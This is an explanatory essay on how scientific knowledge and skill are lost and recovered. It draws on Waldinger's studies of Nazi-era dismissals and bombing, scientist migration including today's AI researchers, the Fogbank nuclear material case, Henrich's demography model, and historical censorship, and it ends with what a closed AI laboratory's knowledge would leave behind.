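In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. The law at first spared people who had held their posts since 1914, had fought in the First World War or had lost a father or son in it. The government withdrew these exemptions in 1935 and extended the dismissals to Austria in 1938. A few years later, Allied bombers destroyed many of the laboratories where the remaining scientists worked. The economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals and the bombing to compare the effects on science of losing people and of losing buildings and equipment.

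### Dismissals and bombs

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, estimated the effect of both losses on the same university departments. According to an earlier draft (Waldinger 2012), he listed every physicist, chemist and mathematician in 105 departments at 35 German and Austrian universities on seven dates between 1926 and 1980. For each date, he counted the papers that each department's members had published in leading journals over about five years.

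The dismissals removed 15 per cent of physicists, 14 per cent of chemists and 19 per cent of mathematicians. The dismissed physicists and mathematicians had received more than 60 per cent of the citations to recent papers in their subjects. Eleven of the dismissed scientists had already won a Nobel Prize or would later win one. Losses varied widely between departments. Heidelberg, for example, lost three of its five mathematicians and two of its 19 chemists, but none of its physicists. This variation allowed Waldinger to compare departments that lost many people with departments that lost nobody.

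Bomb damage was also uneven, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Universities never appeared on Allied target lists, and in 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their target. One raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other towns. Waldinger measured the damage using university archives, which hold reports that departments wrote to get money and materials for rebuilding. When a report described the damage only in words, he converted the description into a percentage by a fixed rule.

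The average department had about ten scientists in 1931, so a 10 per cent loss of staff meant losing about one person. Waldinger expressed output in standard deviations, a measure of how much departments in a subject usually differ.

| | Dismissals | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output after a 10 per cent loss, short run | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations |
| Recovery | Not by 1980 | By 1961 |
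| Papers in leading journals lost by affected departments | 9,576 (33.5%) | 1,028 (5.7%) |
| Period counted | 1933–1980 | 1944–1980 |

By 1970 the bombed departments were doing slightly better than the others, possibly because they had rebuilt with newer equipment.

The fourfold short-run difference between the effects of losing people and losing buildings depends on how well the archives recorded the damage. Departments could borrow rooms from their neighbours, and when Waldinger measured the average damage to all of a university's science buildings, the estimated effect of a 10 per cent loss rose from 0.05 to 0.11. He also used a separately collected measure of damage to correct for errors in the first. The corrected estimates were 0.13 in 1950 and 0.11 in 1961, with full recovery only by 1970. The two short-run effects may therefore be much closer than the headline figures, though the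 difference in how long they lasted appears in every version.

Waldinger calculates that the dismissals contributed about nine times as much as the bombing to the decline of German science. That ratio is less secure, because it adds up differences between departments. If a good physicist who would have gone to Göttingen took a post at an unaffected German university instead, the other university gained what Göttingen lost, and the calculation exaggerates the loss to the country. The comparison also reflects how Germany rebuilt. Governments paid to rebuild bombed institutes, some universities made students work on the reconstruction, and most of the building was finished by the end of the 1950s. The quick recovery shows that money could replace buildings, but Waldinger warns that it does not make them unimportant.

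### Why losing a star lasted

By 1980, departments that had suffered dismissals had hired enough people to be as large as they would otherwise have been, but their output was still lower because the new hires were less productive. Each dismissal reduced the average quality of later hires, measured by citations over their careers, by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, and this effect persisted in 1980.

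Dismissing a scientist in the top 5 per cent lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for dismissing any scientist. Waldinger attributes this to good scientists attracting other good scientists and helping to choose them. At Göttingen, the mathematician David Hilbert helped to bring in the physicist Max Born, who then used his influence to hire James Franck. Both physicists won Nobel Prizes, and the university lost both in 1933. According to *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a Progress Forum essay on the study, Hilbert reportedly told a Nazi official a few years later that Göttingen had no mathematics left.

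Suppose two professors in a department of ten have a quality of 30 and the other eight have a quality of 5, for an average of 10. The government dismisses the two best, and the department replaces them with people of quality 5. If later hires come from a national pool with an average of 10, the department's average returns to 10 as the old staff retire. If each new hire resembles the people already there, the average stays at 5 indefinitely, even though every post is filled.

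German universities probably came closer to the second case because they often hired their own former students. Almost a fifth of the mathematicians who earned doctorates between 1912 and 1940 and later held a university post returned to the university that had trained them. Good candidates were also available after Germany lost the territory that included the universities of Breslau and Königsberg in 1945. Most of the scientists at those universities had to find new posts, but the weakened departments still did not recover.

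### Students and colleagues

The dismissals also harmed people who kept their places. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed everyone who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. Students who had enrolled before 1933 could not have known which professors the government would remove. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once, so they could not keep supervising in private.

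Lowering the quality of a student's professors by one standard deviation reduced the chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also reduced career citations by 6.3, compared with an average of about 11 per student. These students were already highly selected, and many had moved to Göttingen or Berlin to work with the best mathematicians, so the results suggest that good teaching matters even for the most talented.

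Professors who stayed behind, by contrast, published as much as before unless they lost a recent coauthor. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008), a draft covering all 33 German universities between 1925 and 1938, found no effect from losing colleagues in the same department, regardless of their number or quality, or from losing colleagues in the same speciality. But losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by 12.5 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. The drop occurred only among scientists who had written with the lost coauthor in the previous four years. Losing a very good coauthor also reduced a scientist's output of papers written without that person, much as Azoulay and colleagues found after the early deaths of eminent scientists.

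A later abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* attributes the difference between doctoral students and professors to their networks. A doctoral student depends on the department for supervision, problems to work on and introductions, while an established professor can write to collaborators elsewhere. This account fits the evidence, but the lack of an effect on professors could also result from two effects cancelling out. Those who stayed lost people to talk to, but they may have gained laboratory space, students or promotion.

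According to these findings, a department declined because it lost its best people and hired weaker replacements, and because its students had worse careers. The professors who stayed did not do worse work. This explains how the damage could last nearly fifty years, long after most of the professors of 1933 had retired.

### What the receiving countries gained

Most dismissed scientists found posts abroad, many of them in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, measured their effect on American chemistry, a field in which companies patent most of their inventions. Émigré physicists such as Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe were central to the project that built the atomic bomb, but the effect on physics would have been harder to measure because such work was often secret and rarely led to patents.

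The study found 26 dismissed chemists who had worked in the United States. It compared chemical invention in 60 US patent classes that contained a patent by one of these émigrés with invention in 106 classes that contained patents only by other German and Austrian chemists. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose 31 per cent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others. According to NBER's summary, patenting in the émigrés' classes remained higher into the 1950s.

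To check whether the émigrés had chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, the economists looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody was choosing a subject with an American career in mind. This raised the estimate to 71 per cent, which suggests that the émigrés had ended up in less promising fields than average. Historical accounts support this. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish, and American universities were less willing to hire organic chemists than biochemists. As a weakness, the 2013 draft reports that the estimates fall most when the calculation allows each class to follow its own earlier trend.

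American chemists who were already working in these fields did not become more productive. The increase in patenting came from new inventors, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The émigrés' co-inventors became much more active, especially after 1940, and so did the people who had invented with those co-inventors.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about 30 per cent of them to the United States, according to NBER's summary of the research. Others stayed, including some who lived on George Soros's emergency grants for scientists. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) could compare fields because Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised differently during decades of isolation. Soviet authorities opened letters from abroad, and after a political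 campaign against the mathematician Nikolai Luzin in 1936, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian. In the late 1980s they wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper in that field, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one.

American mathematicians in the fields where the Soviets were strong published less after 1992 than expected from their earlier careers. They were less likely to write an outstanding paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. Students supervised by Soviet émigrés did better than other students at the same university, but students whose American supervisors worked on Soviet-style topics lost more than the émigrés' students gained. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the papers the Americans no longer wrote. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that mathematics as a whole had grown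 much.

Despite their different conclusions, neither study found that researchers already in a field became more productive when talented foreigners arrived. Their findings differ on newcomers to the field. Mathematics had a limited number of university posts and journal pages, so an émigré who got a post often took it from an American. Chemistry attracted additional inventors, perhaps because companies could create jobs when a field became profitable. Immigration increases L, the number of researchers in the idea production function, only if somebody pays for more posts. Otherwise it changes who holds them. The quality of research may still improve, but Borjas and Doran's results imply that any such gain in mathematics was small.

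Neither study measures how much migration added to research worldwide. The dismissed chemists could not have worked in Germany, so almost anything they did in America was a net gain. Soviet mathematicians could in principle have continued at home, though in the 1990s many would have struggled to earn a living from research.

### Where AI researchers train and work

AI depends on migration more than most sciences. The think tank MacroPolo traced researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. About 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. At American institutions, researchers with a first degree from China slightly outnumbered those with an American one. The share working in the United States had been 59 per cent in 2019, so China was already keeping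 more of its graduates.

In 2021, 43 per cent of people with doctorates in American science and engineering jobs were foreign-born, as were more than half of those in computing and mathematics, according to the National Science Foundation. These national figures are the nearest substitute for data on frontier companies, which do not routinely publish how many of their researchers were born abroad.

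The newest counts of moves are in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the company Zeki on people who publish AI research, file patents or release models. It lists 220,520 such people in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The net flow into the United States, arrivals minus departures, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are twelve-month averages and appear to be people per month. If so, the yearly gain fell from about 3,900 to about 310, or from nearly 2 per cent of the 2025 American total to 0.14 per cent.

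Stanford HAI describes this as a drop in the number of researchers moving to the United States, but a net flow also falls when more people leave, and the data do not separate arrivals from departures. The data also exclude China. The gains and losses of the 21 countries listed for 2025 almost cancel out, at 41.8 and 41.5 a month, as they would if the data covered only moves among those countries. A researcher who left California for Beijing might therefore not be counted as a departure, and the true American balance could be lower.

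A 2025 follow-up to the MacroPolo study by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, found that 87 of 100 researchers from China who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions. These researchers were already established, so the finding is little evidence of whether the next generation will come.

### Visas and recruitment drives

In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for twelve months, on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, when the worker was outside the country. Students already in the United States who changed to an H-1B did not have to pay. A second change, in force from February 2026, gave better-paid applicants more entries in the annual visa lottery, from one at the lowest of four wage levels to four at the highest.

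Both measures favour AI companies over other employers. An H-1B initially lasts up to three years, so the $100,000 fee comes to about $33,000 a year over a full term. That adds less than a tenth to the cost of a junior researcher on $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic, but about half to the cost of a university researcher on $65,000. Universities are exempt from the lottery, but the fee applied to them too.

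The fee cannot have caused most of the decline in net flow. If the 80 per cent fall that Stanford HAI reports for the last year refers to the same series, net flow was about 130 in 2024, and roughly two-thirds of the decline since 2022 came before 2025. Stanford HAI mentions immigration policy and the location of investment and jobs as possible influences, but does not estimate the effect of either. Layoffs at technology companies in 2022 and 2023 may also have contributed.

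Losing students may matter more in the long run than losing established researchers, if Waldinger's results apply. An established researcher who cannot get a visa can still write papers with American colleagues from abroad, but a student who cannot enrol loses the supervision. New enrolments of international students at American universities fell by about 17 per cent in autumn 2025, according to a survey by the Institute of International Education. The figure covers all subjects, so it does not measure how many future AI researchers went elsewhere.

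Surveys of intentions suggest a much larger movement. When the journal *Nature* asked its readers in March 2025 whether they were considering leaving the United States, 75 per cent of the more than 1,600 scientists who replied said yes. However, people who are thinking of leaving are more likely to answer such a poll, and considering a move does not commit anyone to making one.

Other governments tried to attract these scientists. In 2025 the European Union announced €500 million over three years to bring researchers to Europe, Britain set up a £54 million fund, and Canada promised C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. China created the K visa, which lets young people in science and technology come without a job offer. Nobody has yet shown how many AI researchers moved because of these measures.

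The net flows for 2025 give a starting point for judging them:

| Country | Net flow per month, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | +26.0 |
| United Kingdom | +5.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | +3.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | +2.6 |
| France | +0.1 |
| Germany | −2.4 |
| Canada | −7.1 |
| India | −16.9 |

The United States still gained the most people in 2025, but Britain gained slightly more relative to its existing number of AI researchers, at 0.18 per cent a year against 0.14 for the United States. The programmes had not spent most of their recruitment money by then, so they may still change these figures. Borjas and Doran's results suggest checking whether the money creates new posts, because if it only changes who fills existing ones, a country may gain better researchers without gaining more research.

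### Research that needs vast equipment

German science in the 1940s was cheap compared with AI research today. The essay on Waldinger's study reports that, after a severe air raid, two institutes at the University of Cologne claimed damages of about $300,000 for chemistry and $800,000 for applied physics, in 2011 prices. Anthropic's research compute cost about $33 million a day in the first half of 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware estimate. Even after adjusting for inflation, the two claims together would pay for less than an hour and a half of that compute.

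Waldinger found that bombing did as much harm in mathematics as in chemistry, which is surprising if damage to equipment was the main problem. However, each subject had few departments, so he may have missed a real difference. He also warns that his result might not hold in fields that now depend on very expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, where damage could last longer.

Two studies that a reader of the essay recommends support this warning. Baruffaldi and Gaessler study laboratories that lost equipment in accidents such as natural disasters, and find that losing specialised equipment does the most lasting harm. Helmers and Overman compare the area around the Diamond Light Source, a British machine that produces very bright X-rays for research, with the site that narrowly failed to get it. They find that the machine had a large effect on research.

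In AI, whether equipment is easier to replace than people depends on whether companies can buy chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. A company growing at that rate would make up the loss of a tenth of its chips in about a month. If export controls kept it from buying advanced chips, recovery could take far longer. So for most frontier companies, losing a tenth of their chips would resemble the bombing of a German department that the government was about to rebuild.

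Leading AI researchers who want to train large models have to go where the computing power is, so a company with enough of it may replace a departed star more easily than Göttingen could. A university without it may struggle to replace one at any salary it can afford. The German evidence that stars attract other stars probably applies best to groups that people join mainly for the colleagues, such as university departments and small start-ups.

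The comparison does not hold for the factories that make the chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, and by 2025 it had only begun to make some of them in the United States. If its factories in Taiwan stopped working, no other supplier could replace their output. Rebuilding would take years even with ample money, and would depend on the engineers who know how to run such a plant.

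## How knowledge is lost and recovered

In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory by a year, to 2025. The company said it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the machinery, and it planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan. TSMC already owned every manual and design the factory needed. Arizona was short of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and personal contact and never fully write down. If research depends on such skill, a field can lose abilities when a group breaks up, even though the group's publications survive.

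### Designing nuclear weapons

The best-known argument that knowledge can be lost comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), which draws on the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers. It defines explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", which a document or computer file can carry, and tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). A better archive would save skills that nobody bothered to write down, but not skills that people cannot describe.

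The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The Los Alamos staff grew to several thousand, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

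Scientists in later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and some programmes had much more information. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union still took four years to test its first bomb after making it a priority in August 1945, while Los Alamos had needed a little over two. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took more than five years after deciding in 1947 to build a bomb. These delays are only weak evidence that tacit knowledge mattered, because both countries were poorer than the United States and had to build reactors before they had any plutonium.

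Computer models of a nuclear explosion simplify the physics, and designers learned from test explosions how far to trust them. The United States stopped underground testing in 1992. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied the weapons laboratories, describes older scientists training a new generation to maintain devices that nobody could test (Gusterson 2005). Even replacing one glue with another worried the design teams. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stops and nobody trains successors, nuclear weapons will in a qualified sense have been uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the design instead of copying it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats this loss of skill as one of the things that could make disarmament hard to reverse.

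### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and dismantled the production facilities except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life by 20 to 30 years, so it had to make Fogbank again.

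GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NNSA had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The agency understood the risk and planned for it in three ways:

- It would open a new factory by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process before full production.
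- It would practise on the pilot plant while builders worked on the factory.
- It would develop a substitute that was easier to make.

Plans for the factory, the pilot plant and the Fogbank substitute all went wrong. The factory, Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules. The NNSA ran the pilot plant until 2003, then moved the money to other warheads for a time. It dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, and partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. In March 2007 staff found faults in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

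GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Solving the production problems cost $22 million, developing the substitute after all cost $23 million, and keeping the assembly plant in Texas ready, including keeping its technicians in practice, cost $24 million. The total excludes the new factory. The overrun was about 2.6 per cent of the $2.7 billion that the agency in 2006 expected the whole W76 programme to cost, although that estimate changed almost every year.

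The technical fault turned out to be a missing impurity. *Curating the Stockpile*, a note by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, points to a 2009 Los Alamos article on the subject, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Historic Mysteries, a popular website and a much weaker source than GAO, reports that the new plant cleaned its ingredients with processes that did not exist when Y-12 first made Fogbank, and that the cleaning removed a substance the material needed. The original makers had apparently not known that the substance mattered.

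If that account is right, good records would have helped only a team that followed the old instructions exactly, and that team would have made good Fogbank without knowing why. A team that tried to improve on the instructions would have failed, and the records could not have included a warning because nobody had ever known what to warn about.

The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In answers to common questions, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work, but described the difficulties as normal for any new production line. It had been making usable Fogbank since the spring of 2008 and called it as good as the original, if not better. The Center, which campaigns for arms reductions, argued that GAO had shown bad management rather than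 a lack of expertise.

GAO's evidence fits a mixture of poor management and lost skill. The factory opened a year late, almost exactly the length of the programme's delay, so with better management, people outside the agency might never have noticed the loss of skill. But the plan set aside two years for relearning, which an agency that still had the skill would not have needed. Under either explanation, the United States was able to make Fogbank again within about eight years of starting, with its old pilot plant, a large budget and several laboratories.

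The agency solved a similar problem more quickly for the B61 bomb. It had also stopped making a plastic used in that bomb, and its attempt to make a better one failed at a cost of $11 million. It then reused the old plastic from B61 bombs that the military was scrapping. Surviving products can replace lost skill until the supply runs out.

Thorough records do not guarantee a fast restart. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores in the American stockpile between 1952 and 1989. Coggeshall (2020) reports in *Raiders of the Lost Archive* that the plant documented everything, and that hundreds of boxes of its notebooks, welding procedures and drawings sit in a vault in Denver. Los Alamos still did not complete a new core for the stockpile until 2007, 18 years after production at Rocky Flats ended. Los Alamos also had to equip a plant and meet stricter safety rules, so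 the gap overstates how long it took to recover the skill alone.

The problem keeps recurring. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) lists restarting dormant production among the risks to another warhead programme, the W80-4. The NNSA had again set a date for that programme more than a year earlier than its own risk analysis supported. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now has a division, with an archive, to preserve and teach weapons knowledge, and has changed how it trains newcomers.

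### How many learners a skill needs

Fogbank's makers retired without successors. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich asked what happens when successors exist but there are few of them. Henrich (2004) models people who each try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Average skill changes from one generation to the next by

−α + β(ε + ln N)

N is the number of learners and ln N is its natural logarithm. α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is larger for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how much the copies vary, and ε is a mathematical constant, about 0.577.

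Suppose the best maker of fishhooks has a skill of 100, α is 7 and β is 1. A typical learner reaches 93, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake. The best of 100 learners reaches, on average, 93 + 0.577 + 4.6, or about 98.2. The next generation copies that person, so skill falls by about 1.8 each generation. With 1,000 learners, the best reaches about 100.5 on average, so skill slowly rises.

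The skill of a group of N learners stays constant when β(ε + ln N) = α, so ln N = α/β − ε. If α/β is 7, ln N must be 6.423, which makes N about 616. A smaller group gradually loses the skill, and a larger one improves. The table shows the same calculation for easier and harder skills and applies each to 4,000 learners.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it | Change per generation with 4,000 learners, in units of β |
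|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 |
| 11 | 33,600 | −2.1 |

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed to maintain a skill by about 2.7, so a group can keep its simple skills and lose its complex ones. Adding learners also brings sharply diminishing returns, because going from 100 to 200 raises the rate of improvement by as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

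Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. According to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012), which quotes the science writer Michael Balter, people with sophisticated tools walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas later cut the island off. By the eighteenth century, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants hunted with rocks and crude clubs. *Demography*, a textbook chapter on the model, notes that some Tasmanian skills deteriorated after the separation while others persisted, as one would expect from the table. *Demography and cultural gain / loss*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the model, gives fishhooks as an example of a craft that disappears when too few people are good at it.

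The fit proves little, because archaeologists cannot measure α/β, and a suitable choice of values would fit almost any history. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative cultural evolution and demography*, also objects that the model depends on a particular spread of skill among learners. The spread Henrich chose lets a large group produce a few copies that are far better than the original. If no learner could outdo the teacher, skill would decline in a group of any size.

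Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, points out that everyone in Henrich's model can learn from everyone else. When he gave learners a realistically small number of acquaintances, total population made little difference to average skill under a wide range of conditions. The number of acquaintances and the rate of copying errors usually mattered much more. In Baldini's version, an island of 4,000 people who each know only 100 others may have an average skill closer to what Henrich's model predicts for 100 people than for 4,000.

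Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, object that the model works only if some people are implausibly skilled. They favour a risk-based explanation, in which people make elaborate tools where a failed hunt would be disastrous. Tasmanians might then have chosen to give up complicated equipment, rather than lost it, because simple equipment fed them well enough.

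Vaesen and three colleagues went further in 2016, arguing that models of this kind link population size to culture only under implausible conditions and that the archaeological record does not support the link. Henrich and others replied that the critics had ignored evidence, including studies that connect population size with rates of innovation. The cause of the Tasmanian changes remains in dispute.

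Baldini's version is the most useful one for research. It suggests that a field's ability to keep a difficult skill depends on how many people learn it directly from those who are good at it, which a long list of members or subscribers may not reflect. The later careers of German mathematics students who lost their professors in 1933 also suggest this.

### Scientific writing in the Islamic world

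From the late eighth century, scholars in Baghdad, the capital of the Abbasid caliphs, translated most of the Greek science and philosophy they could find into Arabic. The historian Dimitri Gutas showed in *Greek Thought, Arabic Culture* (1998) that most of the ruling class paid for this work, including caliphs, officials, generals and merchants. Three wealthy brothers, the Banu Musa, reportedly spent 500 dinars a month, about two kilograms of gold, on translation. Astronomers, doctors and mathematicians then built on these texts for centuries.

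Many historians believe that science in the Islamic world declined from the eleventh or twelfth century, and some blame religious authorities. In *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, the economist Eric Chaney (2016) tried to measure the decline using the books in Harvard University's library and a catalogue of books compiled in seventeenth-century Istanbul. He found that the proportion of works on scientific subjects fell during the medieval period.

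He thinks the timing fits a change in institutions better than the other explanations. Secular government weakened, and religious leaders gained political power and discouraged subjects that might undermine their authority. A later version of the study, Chaney (2023), adds a geographical test. The institutional changes spread from east to west across the Islamic world, and the decline in scientific output followed the same route. A single event that affected everyone at once, such as an influential book against philosophy, would not produce that pattern.

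The test is less able to separate causes that spread together. Religious colleges spread west with new rulers, who also replaced the officials and courts that had employed scientists. Scholars could have left science because clerics disapproved of it or because their patrons had gone, and the decline would have followed much the same geographic pattern either way.

Measuring a proportion can also mislead, because the scientific share can fall while the number of scientific works rises. If authors wrote 100 scientific works out of 1,000 in one century and 150 out of 3,000 in a later one, the share would halve from 10 to 5 per cent while the number rose by half. Growth in religious writing alone could produce an apparent decline. The sources are also selective, since a seventeenth-century catalogue lists books that readers had kept until then, and a modern library holds what its librarians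 chose to buy.

Gutas and the historians George Saliba and Sonja Brentjes doubt that Arabic science declined in the Middle Ages, or at least that it declined early. In thirteenth-century Egypt, Ibn al-Nafis described how blood passes through the lungs. A Mongol ruler whose army had sacked Baghdad in 1258 founded a major observatory the next year at Maragha, in Iran, where astronomers revised Greek models of the planets. Gutas argues that the translations ended because Arabic science had moved beyond the Greek texts and patrons no longer needed them.

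*Narratives of Science, Old and New*, the introduction to a book on science in the Islamic world, examines the origins of the story of decline. Local scholars in the colonial period contrasted a distant golden age with the centuries just before the colonial powers arrived, and both sides in their debates accepted the contrast. This history is a reason to check whether later researchers looked for evidence of decline because they already expected it, but it does not refute Chaney's figures. Nor do a few brilliant exceptions, since a field can produce famous work while fewer people enter it. Chaney's evidence is stronger for a falling share of scientific writing than for any one cause of the fall.

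Much of the knowledge survived, and other people recovered it with texts, translators and money. In the ninth century the Baghdad translator Hunayn ibn Ishaq searched Mesopotamia, Syria, Palestine and Egypt for one work by the Greek physician Galen and found about half of it, in Damascus. Three centuries later Gerard of Cremona moved to Toledo, in Spain, to read Ptolemy's astronomy in Arabic, and translated some 70 works into Latin. Three books of a treatise on curves by the Greek mathematician Apollonius survived only in Arabic. The English astronomer Edmond Halley learned the language to translate them, and in 1710 published them with his own reconstruction of another book that was entirely lost.

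Mathematicians can recover lost work well this way because a written proof contains nearly everything a trained reader needs. Halley could rebuild a missing book from hints about its contents, but the staff at Y-12 still made faulty batches even though they had a pilot plant and some records.

### Catholic censorship in Italy

Italy lost its scientific lead in the seventeenth century, and the Catholic Church, which issued its first general Index of Prohibited Books in 1559, is often blamed. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) estimated how much the bans contributed to the decline. They built a database of members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, recording their publications and whether the Church had censored their work.

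Censorship can reduce knowledge in two ways. It makes banned books harder to find, so later scholars learn less from them. It also discourages people from writing such books, which pushes talented people into safer subjects. A count of banned titles would capture only part of the first effect and none of the second, because it leaves out books that people were afraid to write.

Blasutto and de la Croix therefore used a structural model, a set of equations describing how scholars learn from existing books and choose whether their work will comply with Church teaching. They chose values that made the model reproduce patterns in the data, then used it to calculate what would have happened without censorship. An earlier draft, Blasutto and de la Croix (February 2023), describes the main patterns. Censored authors were at first of higher quality than the others, but both this gap and the amount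 of censorship shrank over time. Successful censorship would produce the same pattern, because the best scholars would have moved to permitted subjects and left less for the censors to ban.

Censorship lowered the average scholar's publications in Italy by an estimated 43 per cent, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' summary of the study. About half of this drop came from scholars choosing to study more compliant subjects.

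Unlike an estimate from a natural experiment, this one depends on the model. Italy also suffered a severe plague in 1630 and lost trade to the Atlantic ports, and if the model understates how much these contributed to the decline, it overstates the Church's role. A single percentage therefore makes the size of the effect look more certain than it is. The evidence that people changed subject is more convincing, because grant applicants and young academics respond similarly to much milder pressures.

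The rest of Europe lost much less than Italy. The Church condemned Galileo in 1633, but a Dutch printer published his last great work, on motion and the strength of materials, in 1638, and readers in Protestant countries could use it at once. Italian printers could not issue an approved edition of his banned *Dialogue* until 1744, and the book stayed on the Church's Index of banned books until the 1835 edition. Political division helped protect his work, as it had helped scholars when princes competed for them, because no censor controlled every press. Italy could restore the texts by changing policy and finding a printer, but it also had to train people again in subjects that two or three generations had avoided.

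### What a closed AI laboratory would take with it

An AI company would leave far better records than the makers of Fogbank did, because a program is an exact set of instructions and training runs produce detailed logs. The company could also store the finished model. Like the plastic from the scrapped bombs, the model would still work, and engineers could copy it without limit.

Having a finished model and its code is not enough to learn how to build a better one or why the code was written that way. In 2022 researchers at Meta published *OPT*, a paper on a language model with 175 billion weights, together with the diary they had kept during training. The run used 992 chips for about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. When training became unstable, the team lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each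 adjustment to the weights, and restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model. The diary records what they did each time, but a newcomer would still need experience to judge how long to wait before intervening.

AI research has had a case similar to the Fogbank impurity. In 2017 OpenAI published PPO, a method of training by trial and error that researchers later used on language models. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that most of PPO's advantage over an earlier method came from small choices in the code, such as how it scaled rewards. The PPO paper had presented a different feature as the main improvement. Anyone who rebuilt PPO from that central idea alone would have got worse results and might have blamed the idea. Other researchers could find the reason because the code was public. If it had belonged to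 a company that closed without releasing it, they would have had to rediscover those choices by experiment.

An old method can stop working even when all its files survive, because something it depends on has changed, just as better cleaning spoiled Fogbank. Training code depends on particular chips and on software libraries that change several times a year, so a program left unmaintained for a few years might no longer run, or might give slightly different results. But old methods lose value quickly in AI, so much of the lost knowledge would be knowledge that nobody wanted any more.

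The largest difference between Y-12 and an AI company is that nobody else in the United States was making Fogbank, whereas several companies train large Transformers. If one of them closed, its staff would probably take their skill to the others within months. The world would still lose the team's shared habits and its record of failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish and a new employer may have to repeat. The company's own country could lose more if the staff moved abroad.

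Skill in an unpopular method is much more likely to be lost, and a shortage of it may have held back the LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Neural networks survived their unfashionable years partly because a few groups kept training students. If the only laboratory working seriously on some alternative to the Transformer closed, its papers might remain with nobody left who could get the method to work. A later team that failed to reproduce the results could then easily conclude that the method was bad.

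A company could find out how much of its knowledge is tacit by asking newcomers to rebuild one of its older models from the files, without help from the original team. The extra time and compute they needed would measure how much the files left out. This test would be easiest to run while the original team still worked there and could explain afterwards what had gone wrong.

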